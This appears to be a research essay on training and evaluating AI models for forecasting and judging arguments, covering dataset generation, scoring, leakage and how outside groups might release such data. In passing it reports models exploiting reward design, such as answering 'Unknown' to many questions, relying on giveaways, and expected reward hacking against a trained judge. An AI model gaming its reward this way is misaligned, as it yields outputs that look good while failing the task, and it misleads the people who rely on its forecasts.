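More than 40% of the questions chosen as the best still contained the answer. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to rely on giveaways. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the team had removed only the giveaways.

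In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used AI models to write 1,499 questions about events that had not happened yet. Several months later, the models searched the web to resolve the questions. The team estimates that about 96% of the system's questions are clear and checkable, a higher rate than on Metaculus.

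### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (f - o)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability the model gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model had given a 70% chance that Ukraine's parliament would confirm Svyrydenko by 17 July. Parliament confirmed her, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it hadn't, the score would have been 0.49. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

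A forecaster gets its best expected score under this rule by reporting its actual probability estimate. If the model estimates 70% and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25.

When a question has several possible answers, researchers calculate the Brier score by adding up the squared differences between forecast probability and outcome for all of them. For a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the simpler formula, which uses only one of the two answers. Brier scores from different studies can't be compared directly, because the studies may use different formulas and some question sets are harder than others.

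Good scores require calibration, which means events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They also require telling likely events from unlikely ones. A model that gave every event the same average probability would be well calibrated but useless.

These scores suit RL in that two attempts at a forecast almost never give exactly the same probability, so their scores differ and the model can keep learning from them. A model stops learning from a code-repair task once every attempt passes. But forecast scores depend heavily on luck. If an event with a 10% chance happens, training rewards the attempts that gave it the highest probability, even if their reasoning was poor. The luck evens out only over many questions.

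The exact reward also matters. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model using only a variant of the Brier score as the reward, it answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned almost no reward. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced that share to about 4%.

### Keeping the future out

A lab can test a model's forecasting on events that have already happened. If the model's training data ends in April, the lab can ask it about events in May and score the answers immediately. This is called backtesting or past-casting, and it works only if the model has no way to learn what happened.

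One risk is that the model's training data already contains the outcome, so the questions have to be about events after that data ends. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review based on 11 analyses by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers only told models to pretend not to know the outcome.

The articles a model reads can also reveal the answer. Publishers update old pages, and search engines may rank pages using information from after the forecast date. Finnveden pointed out that dating errors in one direction are mostly harmless. If an archive dates an old article too late, the model has slightly less to read, but if it dates a new article too early, the model may see the outcome.

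Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and let their models read only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released a larger system built on the same source, with 18.8 million dated articles and 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. A model can search the news as it stood on one date, make a forecast, then move to a later date and forecast again. The system uses the publisher's date for each article where possible, and otherwise the date the archive captured the page. The publisher's date could still be too early if someone later changed the text without updating the date.

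Such errors may explain some impressive results. The Metaculus review describes a system that slightly beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, but the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. The review names faulty dates in Google's search results as one plausible cause.

Forecasting questions must be newer than the model's training data, so every fixed set eventually becomes unsuitable for new models, a problem Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. The training events in Forecast-Dojo had all closed before March 2026, so the training data of a model trained on text up to that month may already include their outcomes.

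### Models trained on resolved questions

RL on resolved questions has improved relatively small models a good deal. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. Three studies in 2026 also reported large gains: *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues), Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (written by the forecasting company Mantic) and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues).

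| Study | Training questions | Model trained | Gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Recent market questions, plus synthetic ones | 14 billion parameters | Much better calibration | Matched or beat o1 on accuracy |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news, plus 2,000 from Metaculus | Qwen3 8B | Better accuracy and calibration | Better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b |
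| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Questions with real-world outcomes | Qwen3 32B | Brier score 27% better, calibration error halved | Beat Qwen3 235B |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus score up from 38.6 to 45.8 | Slightly above Gemini 3 Pro |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, most at several dates | GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) | Accuracy up from 41.6% to 50.5%, Brier score down from 0.731 to 0.626 | About level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

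Anyone can download the training questions from *Future-as-Label*, as well as OpenForesight and Forecast-Dojo, which supplied the events for AlphaBet.

Training on OpenForesight also improved the Qwen model's calibration beyond forecasting, on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two benchmarks of science and general reasoning. A developer could use this to reduce false statements by having the model decline to answer when its confidence is low. The model's forecasts also contradicted one another less on questions about events as late as 2028.

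Training transferred less reliably when the model had to do its own research. Chandak and colleagues gave their model articles that a search system had already selected. The AlphaBet team trained GLM-4.5-Air by that method and then let it do its own research. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo but improved on another benchmark. The model also made fewer searches and read less than before training.

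AlphaBet also trains the model to do the research, but most of the gain came from turning the same evidence into better probabilities, which improved the Brier score by about 0.06. Finding better evidence improved it by another 0.011 to 0.016.

The dated archive made the questions more useful. Training on the 1,028 events with one forecast date each lowered the Brier score to 0.668, while using several dates per event lowered it to 0.626. The single-date version therefore achieved only about 60% of the full gain. A group that publishes questions without the dated news leaves out part of what a model could learn from them.

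None of these studies compares a public question set with one that a lab generated for itself, so they don't show how much the public sets add to what a lab could make on its own.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Live benchmarks avoid the leakage problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and generates the rest from databases of share prices and other data. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

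Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in the questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that an entrant could do well on market questions largely by copying the current market price. ForecastBench shows entrants this price, and none of the 527 entrants tested by 11 August had reliably beaten it.

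Metaculus has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 lead is far too small to rule out chance, though professionals still held the top four places in the individual ranking.

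Forecasting RL probably explains little of this progress. Most AI forecasters are general models with added software that guides their research, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Mantic's system beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast in autumn 2025 without fine-tuning. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems.

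### What a lab could generate for itself

A lab could easily replace a fixed set of ordinary news questions. The questions in OpenForesight came from five news outlets and resolved over 16 months, at about 3,300 a month. At that rate, a lab could collect 10,000 questions, as many as Mantic used, from about three months of news. It could choose months that its newest model's training data doesn't cover, which the makers of a fixed set can't do for future models. Chandak and colleagues also published their prompts, so the lab wouldn't have to design the pipeline from scratch.

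Reliably dated text is harder to reproduce, because nobody can go back and capture a web page as it looked in 2024. But leading labs have collected web text for years and presumably have dated copies of much of it. Smaller developers depend more on public archives, which have gaps. Chandak and colleagues used an archive from the non-profit Common Crawl, and found that Reuters and the Associated Press no longer allow even Common Crawl to copy their articles. A rich lab could probably pay for access.

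Questions on neglected subjects may add more to a lab's training. Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus has many about technology, and all the main platforms have too many about American politics. Forecast-Dojo narrows the range further by keeping only events with plenty of trading and news coverage. A lab that generates questions from the news would also get few on subjects that journalists rarely cover.

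Conditional questions are also neglected. They ask what will happen if something else happens first, such as how crime would change if police funding changed. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Usable conditional questions are also hard to collect, because a question can't be scored if its condition is never met. If each condition has a 10% chance, 1,000 questions produce only about 100 usable outcomes.

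Even a usable outcome doesn't show what caused it. For example, the economy might be bad after an election because it was already bad before the vote and helped decide it. The Institute is trying to get around this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A lab could easily copy the method once it knew about it, so the main contribution may be the idea.

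AI progress is another subject that forecasters predict poorly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Better questions might help, but this subject produces few independent outcomes to learn from, because one unexpectedly strong model can settle many questions at once.

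Long-range questions written in advance avoid hindsight, an advantage that a lab can't buy later. Someone who writes questions about 2026 after the fact already knows which events mattered, and news reports cover events that happened more than events that people expected but that never happened.

New long-range questions are more useful for testing than for training, though. If a group publishes 1,000 questions today about 2031, anyone can record a model's forecasts now and score them in five years. But to train a model on those five-year forecasts in 2031, a lab would need one that had read nothing from the intervening years, and that model would be either very old or specially built. Finnveden suggested building models that have seen no data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also argues that models with strict historical cutoffs could be among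 the most useful near-term investments in forecasting. One such model would make many past events usable as long-range questions, so it might be more useful than any list of new ones.

Recording human forecasters' reasoning takes skilled people's time, and forecasters who already know the outcome can't faithfully reconstruct their earlier thinking. For short-range questions, models can learn from outcomes alone and already forecast almost as well as professionals. Records of human reasoning would matter more for events years away, where there are few outcomes to learn from.

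Training models to copy human conclusions could even make them perform worse. Metaculus optimised a prompt to bring a model's forecasts closer to those of the Metaculus community. The new prompt did bring them closer, but it earned 2.76 points per question in a live tournament, against 4.71 for the original prompt.

### Whether labs train for forecasting

The points above concern what a lab could do. If no leading lab trains models to forecast, it matters little how cheaply labs could generate the questions.

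There is little public evidence on whether AI labs already train their models to forecast. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that, to its knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained the general models used in the best forecasting systems for the task. Its own results fit that view. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained 7 points from training on about 10,000 questions, which would be surprising if OpenAI had already trained it heavily on similar ones. The trained model's errors also differed enough from the leading models' that two of the five forecasts in the best combination came from it. But gpt-oss-120b is an open model that started well behind the leaders, and OpenAI may have trained its stronger models differently.

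Well-resourced companies have also shown signs of interest. xAI and Google DeepMind entered their own systems in ForecastBench. The rules allow search tools and combinations of models as well as fine-tuning, so the entries don't show that either company trained a model on forecasting questions. Most of the AlphaBet team work at Amazon, so Amazon has studied the method but may not use it in its products.

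Labs have more commercial reason to improve forecasting than to improve judgements about free will, since investors and businesses would pay for accurate predictions. Forethought thinks the willingness to invest in forecasting probably already exists. If so, leading labs already have their own forecasting questions or could have them within months, and another set of ordinary questions would add almost nothing to their training.

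If the labs aren't interested, they probably won't use a free set either. A published result showing a large gain from a small amount of training might do more to change their minds. Other people's methods were useful to Mantic, for example, even though it didn't need their questions. It generated its own training questions with a pipeline that it describes as similar to those of Bosse and colleagues and *Future-as-Label*.

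## What outside groups should build and how they should release it

A group that builds an epistemic dataset usually wants labs to train on it. This makes it hard to also claim that the release won't speed up AI development, as some groups that worry about the pace would like to. If labs lack equally good data, the release can improve their models' judgement, but it may improve their general ability as well. The release won't speed anything up if labs already have such data, but then training on it won't improve any model's judgement either.

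The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* lists three beliefs that are hard to reconcile: outsiders can readily improve skills such as messy conceptual reasoning, those skills overlap with the ones AI research needs, and labs have already found the easy ways to speed up AI. A group can resolve the conflict by giving up the second belief, but the post says the skills probably can't be separated that cleanly.

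### The factor that benefit and harm share

Let *D* be a set's counterfactual training value in days. It is the chance that a developer uses the set, multiplied by the number of days by which the set would bring that developer's epistemic skills forward. The net value of the release is then

$$N = D \times (b - h \times t)$$

Here *b* is the benefit of having the epistemic skills one day sooner, *h* is the harm of having general ability one day sooner, and *t* is the number of days of general progress that come with each day of epistemic progress. *t* has to account for what the developer would have trained on instead. If an epistemic task set takes computing power away from coding tasks, *t* could be negative.

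*D* multiplies both the benefit and the harm of a release. The release does more good than harm only if *t* is below *b*/*h*. Better tasks or a friend inside a lab can raise *D*, but if *t* is above *b*/*h*, that increases the net harm.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Leading lab | Leading lab, more transfer | Trailing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of use | 20% | 20% | 50% |
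| Days saved if used | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| *D* | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| *t* | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| *h* | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| *N* | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If the leading lab became twice as likely to use the set, the first result would rise to +2 and the second would fall to −2. The last column is for a hypothetical developer that lets anyone download its models. Few important decisions depend on those models, so *b* is low, and users can remove the safeguards, so *h* is high relative to *b*. An open release that reached both this developer and the lab in the first column would have a net value of zero, while giving the set only to the lab would have a net value of +1.

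Someone else could fill in the last column quite differently. Finnveden argued in a 2024 essay for Forethought that AI companies, governments and opposition parties should get strong epistemic tools at about the same time, so they can check one another. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.2 for that reason changes the trailing developer's −1 to +1.

The formula covers only training. People can also use a public test to measure how well models reason, and that benefit doesn't depend on *D*. A group that is sure its work adds nothing to training should therefore defend it as measurement.

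### What evidence would fill in the numbers

Staff at a lab can say whether they would use a set and how soon they would have built one themselves. An ablation can show what the set adds. People will always disagree about *b* and *h*, but they only need to agree roughly on the ratio between them, which is the highest acceptable value of *t*.

Almost nobody has measured *t*, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The LessWrong post points out that training on logic problems has improved models on unrelated mathematics. It also cites the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a modest way to get more careful answers but helped lead to reasoning models.

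Other results suggest that epistemic training can have quite narrow effects. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and its score on open-ended forecasts barely changed, from −0.009 to 0.004 on a scale where higher is better. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised it to 0.086 but didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. If learning doesn't carry over between two formats of forecasting, large gains in AI research seem unlikely. However, their finished model's calibration did improve on general benchmarks. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has tested whether this kind of training carries over to expert tournaments or to trading with real money.

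Rankings of existing models don't help much in estimating *t*. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that scores on LMCA, their set of rated arguments, broadly followed general ability. Newer and larger models usually scored higher than older and smaller ones from the same company. This suggests that general training improves the judging of arguments, but estimating *t* requires evidence on whether training models to judge arguments improves their general ability.

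Finnveden gives some reasons to expect a low *t* for certain skills. People building technology usually have quick feedback and precise mathematical models. Understanding the world more often requires combining messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias, so methods that help with one may help less with the other. He admits there are exceptions, and he only suspects that favouring understanding over building is good.

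### Who receives the set, and when

A small task set can raise a weak model to the level of much stronger ones on a single skill. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training an open Qwen model with RL on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. On 265 held-out questions, its error score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The difference in scores is far too small to show that the Qwen model is better, but anyone who can run an open model could now get forecasts of about that quality for roughly a cent each.

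Whether that is good again depends on *t*. Cheap forecasts could help charities and small newspapers. But the LessWrong post warns that outsiders may find it easier to improve open models than the leading labs' models, and that improving open models could be dangerous.

Timing affects both *b* and *h*. LMCA argues that a month's gain is worth most before AI acquires more dangerous abilities. The post replies that some safety work needs calendar time, and that campaigning for a pause, raising money and developing ways to verify how companies use their computing all suffer if AI arrives sooner. It also argues that *b* may be smaller than it looks, because people must trust a model before handing safety research to it, and trust will probably be harder to get than skill.

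### Two tests for work that lasts

Models improve so quickly that much epistemic work becomes obsolete within a year or two. Finnveden suggests two ways to avoid this. The first is to "leverage computation rather than human knowledge", because methods that improve with more computing tend to overtake methods built on human expertise, an observation AI researchers call the bitter lesson. The second is to avoid building things that others will build better, such as general-purpose agents or methods for training on synthetic data, which companies already have huge incentives to develop.

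In 2024 Finnveden thought that automatically written and resolved forecasting questions passed both tests. They still pass the first, but they do worse on the second now that several teams have published working pipelines that any lab can copy. Outside groups therefore need to reapply the tests every year or so.

A project that fails them can still be useful. A benchmark or demonstration can persuade a lab or a government to invest in better judgement even if it soon becomes outdated, and the people who built it will be quicker to improve the next model. Finnveden calls these indirect benefits and is only somewhat convinced by them, because important people may form their views of AI from general impressions and ignore specialised tests.

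Forethought's 2026 advice starts from the expectation that AI will do more and more of the research and programming. It describes three ways to prepare the data that epistemic tools will need:

- Collect it now, for instance by gathering many human judgements about which decisions were wise.
- Set up a pipeline that collects it over time, such as recording the internal discussions of researchers whose work AI might later take over.
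- Design a process that creates it automatically, such as a game a model plays against itself in which more computing reliably leads to truer answers.

Collecting and recording come early because they take human time, which more AI labour may not reduce. The reason to design automatic processes is that models might be able to learn a great deal from the right process before they can invent it.

### Where the two sets of advice conflict

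Hand-made expert ratings seem to do badly on Finnveden's first test because they consist of human knowledge, but Forethought's advice favours them. As machines take over other parts of research, human judgement becomes a larger share of the cost, and conceptual questions may have no other source of truth.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a paper by the team behind LMCA, suggests that the conflict is smaller than it seems. The team trained the open model Qwen 3.6-27B to predict expert ratings of critiques, repeating the training on five different divisions of the data. The model became a better judge every time, and closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. In a longer run on one division, training on 262 rated critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053. The error reflects how often, and how badly, the model misorders critiques of the same position.

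Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one test, the expert considered some model-written critiques nearly worthless. The untrained model gave 29% of these a score of at least 0.9, while the trained model gave none of them a score that high. The improvement remained when the team had the critiques reworded, which suggests that the trained model wasn't just reacting to the style of machine writing.

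So a few hundred ratings were enough to train a judge that can score any number of machine-written arguments. This largely satisfies both sets of advice, because it uses computing to apply a standard based on human knowledge at scale. But the team expects reward hacking to be a major challenge once a lab trains a second model against the judge.

A generator without any human judgement has the opposite problem. DebateLab@KIT, a philosophy project, has software that produces artificial debates as argument maps, which are diagrams of how claims support or attack one another. A program can check that a model's map is valid and has the requested number of claims, but not whether the arguments are any good. Such tasks use computation very well, but they could train a model to produce valid maps of poor arguments.

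If models soon judge arguments better than experts do, the experts' old ratings will be of little use for training. A group that rates arguments by hand should therefore focus on cases where the best models disagree with one another or with the experts, and stop once the experts no longer judge those cases better than the models do.

There is a stronger case for collecting data by hand when it is about people's reactions to AI, because nobody can collect it later. Finnveden proposes experiments on which arguments and conversations with AI lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. Unlike models, people can't make honest forecasts of past events, so anyone who wants to know in 2029 whether AI advice in 2026 improved people's three-year forecasts has to record those forecasts now.

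Finnveden's second test also limits the advice to set up pipelines. Labs can record their own researchers more easily than outside groups can, but outside groups have an advantage in recording people the labs don't employ, such as judges, historians or policy analysts.

### Five forms of release

A group that has chosen what to build still has to decide who gets it.

| Form | Training value | Measurement value | Control over use |
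|---|---|---|---|
| Open training set | High for small developers, low for labs with similar data | Low once models have trained on it | Almost none |
| Open set with a held-out test | As above, for the open part | High while the test stays secret and unsolved | Over the test only |
| Access on request | Limited to approved users | High if somebody publishes scores | Good at first, then depends on the users |
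| Direct supply to labs | High if the labs lack such data | High for the labs, low for the public | By contract |
| Rubric or generator alone | High for developers with experts or computing | Good, because new tests are easy to make | None |

OpenForesight, the forecasting set by Chandak and colleagues, is a good case for releasing everything. The training questions cost about $2,200 to make and the test questions another $800, so a rich lab saves almost nothing by downloading them. University groups save more than the price of the questions, because they can also skip many of the failed experiments. All the experiments together took about 20,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for the final training run.

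The main objection to an open set is that its makers can't take it back or choose who trains on it, and it may mostly help developers they don't trust. The makers can add a canary string, which *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces to the 2022 benchmark BIG-bench, but a careless developer won't filter for it.

Keeping a test secret preserves some ability to measure progress, as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI does. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the benchmark's public training tasks introduce every basic concept a solver needs, such as the idea of an object, and that each task follows a different rule. A model therefore can't pass the secret test by memorising public answers, but it can still prepare for the format. Google's Gemini 3, for example, received the puzzles as plain numbers but reasoned about them in the benchmark's own colours. The best argument against this form of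 release is that a rising score may partly reflect practice on the public tasks. Testing a closed model also means sending the secret questions to its developer's servers.

Sharing data only on request, as Redwood chose to do with LMCA, keeps it away from most developers without hiding the results. Epoch AI publishes models' scores on LMCA, although the public can't see the arguments. Deciding whom to admit is difficult. In *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team said it couldn't commit to reading research proposals, so capable researchers it doesn't know may not get access. Larger groups could pay someone to review applications, but they would still have to trust whoever they approved.

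A group's tasks are most likely to be used if it supplies them directly to a lab. The group can also ask for something in return, such as the result of an ablation. Finnveden wants epistemic projects to work closely with AI companies, partly because outsiders may fall behind if labs keep their best models to themselves. But supplying labs directly strengthens the companies that are already ahead, and it increases *D* without changing *t*. A private arrangement with a lab can also quickly damage trust in a public benchmark, as happened with FrontierMath. Before anyone contributes a task, a group that supplies a lab directly should announce the funding, who has access to the data and what the lab may do with it.

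Publishing only a rubric or a generator avoids some of these problems. There are no fixed questions to leak, and users can make new ones when the old ones become outdated. Chandak and colleagues described their general method before their dataset for that reason. But this form of release also gives its makers the least control. The LessWrong post argues that even vague details can be enough to reproduce a technique, and that a technique for improving philosophical reasoning might work just as well for AI research. Filtering data can't stop a developer from using an idea. Users of a rubric also can't check whether their raters apply it properly unless the makers include some rated examples.

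For ordinary forecasting, it is probably best to publish the question generator, a sample of its questions, and a test about events that haven't happened yet. For rated arguments, it would be better to publish a rubric and a few dozen examples, and to share a larger set on request for testing and for training judges. Groups with little money may do more good by publicly testing other people's epistemic tools than by building their own. Forethought suggests this as a compromise because it could be cheaper and would give large companies a reason to improve their tools.

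### What to do before building

A full dataset can take years of expert time, and a group can learn most of what it needs from a few hundred tasks. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the skill, the developers who should have it, and the highest value of *t* that would be acceptable. Decide in advance what to publish if the results look dangerous. The LessWrong post recommends fixing such a policy beforehand and inviting critics to attack the plan.
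2. Ask people at labs and at data suppliers whether they already have such tasks, and what a set would need before they used it.
3. Make about 300 tasks with the intended experts and record the hours. Have a second expert attempt or rate some of them without seeing the first expert's work.
4. Have a model make a matched synthetic set with the same number of tasks, the same subjects and the same format, using only a short description of the skill. Check both sets for errors with equal care.
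5. Train copies of an open model on each set and compare them.
6. Choose what to build and how to release it from the results.

The experiment in step 5 needs at least four copies of the model. One trains on the expert set, one on the synthetic set, and one on ordinary tasks of the kind the developer would otherwise use. These three should get the same amount of compute, and the fourth gets no extra training. The LMCA team's experiment is a good starting point, but it compared the trained judge only with untrained models, so it can't show whether experts were necessary.

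For rated arguments, it would help to make two synthetic sets from the same critiques, one rated by a stronger model and the other by the model being trained. A small developer could use a stronger model's ratings instead of experts' ratings. Opus 4.8's might work nearly as well as the experts', since it judged critiques better than the original Qwen model did. A leading lab's model would have to supply its own ratings.

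The choice of training settings can easily distort the comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on versions of a web dataset. They found that a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training adjusts the model, could reverse which version looked better. Using identical settings for every dataset may therefore favour one of them. To address this, they used a very low learning rate. The resulting ranking of 23 datasets with a 125-million-parameter model almost exactly matched the ranking with a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

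Those results concern the first stage of training, on ordinary text. For a few hundred tasks, it is simpler to tune the settings separately for each set. The length of training matters too. In the LMCA experiment, the error fell from 0.076 after three passes through the data to 0.053 after twelve. Stopping a comparison at three passes might have made the set that improved the model faster look better, even if the other set improved it more in the end.

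A small model's response to data is still useful evidence. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changing the training data generally affected models of 57 million and 760 million parameters in similar ways, although the smaller ones used 175 times less compute. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so a group should run its experiment on models of at least two sizes to see whether the expert set's lead shrinks as the model grows.

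Each copy should then take three kinds of test. New tasks, rated by experts who contributed to neither set, show whether the skill improved. Reworded versions show whether the model learned more than style. General tests of coding, mathematics and research work are needed to estimate *t*, and these require many problems. Suppose the skill improves by 5 points and general ability by 0.5. With 32 attempts per problem, a test of 300 problems is too noisy to detect the 0.5-point gain reliably, but 5,000 problems would cut the random error to about 0.13 points. To convert points into days, the group can divide each gain by the rate at which recent models have improved on the same test.

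| Result | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| The synthetic set works as well as the expert set | Publish the description and the generator, and don't build the full set |
| The expert set works better and *t* is clearly acceptable | Build it, and offer it to the developers chosen in step 1 |
| The expert set works better but *t* is too high | Keep the tasks as a private test and publish only scores |
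| The expert set works better but *t* is too uncertain | Enlarge the general tests before enlarging the set |
| Neither set beats ordinary tasks | Use the tasks for measurement, if existing tests don't already cover the skill |
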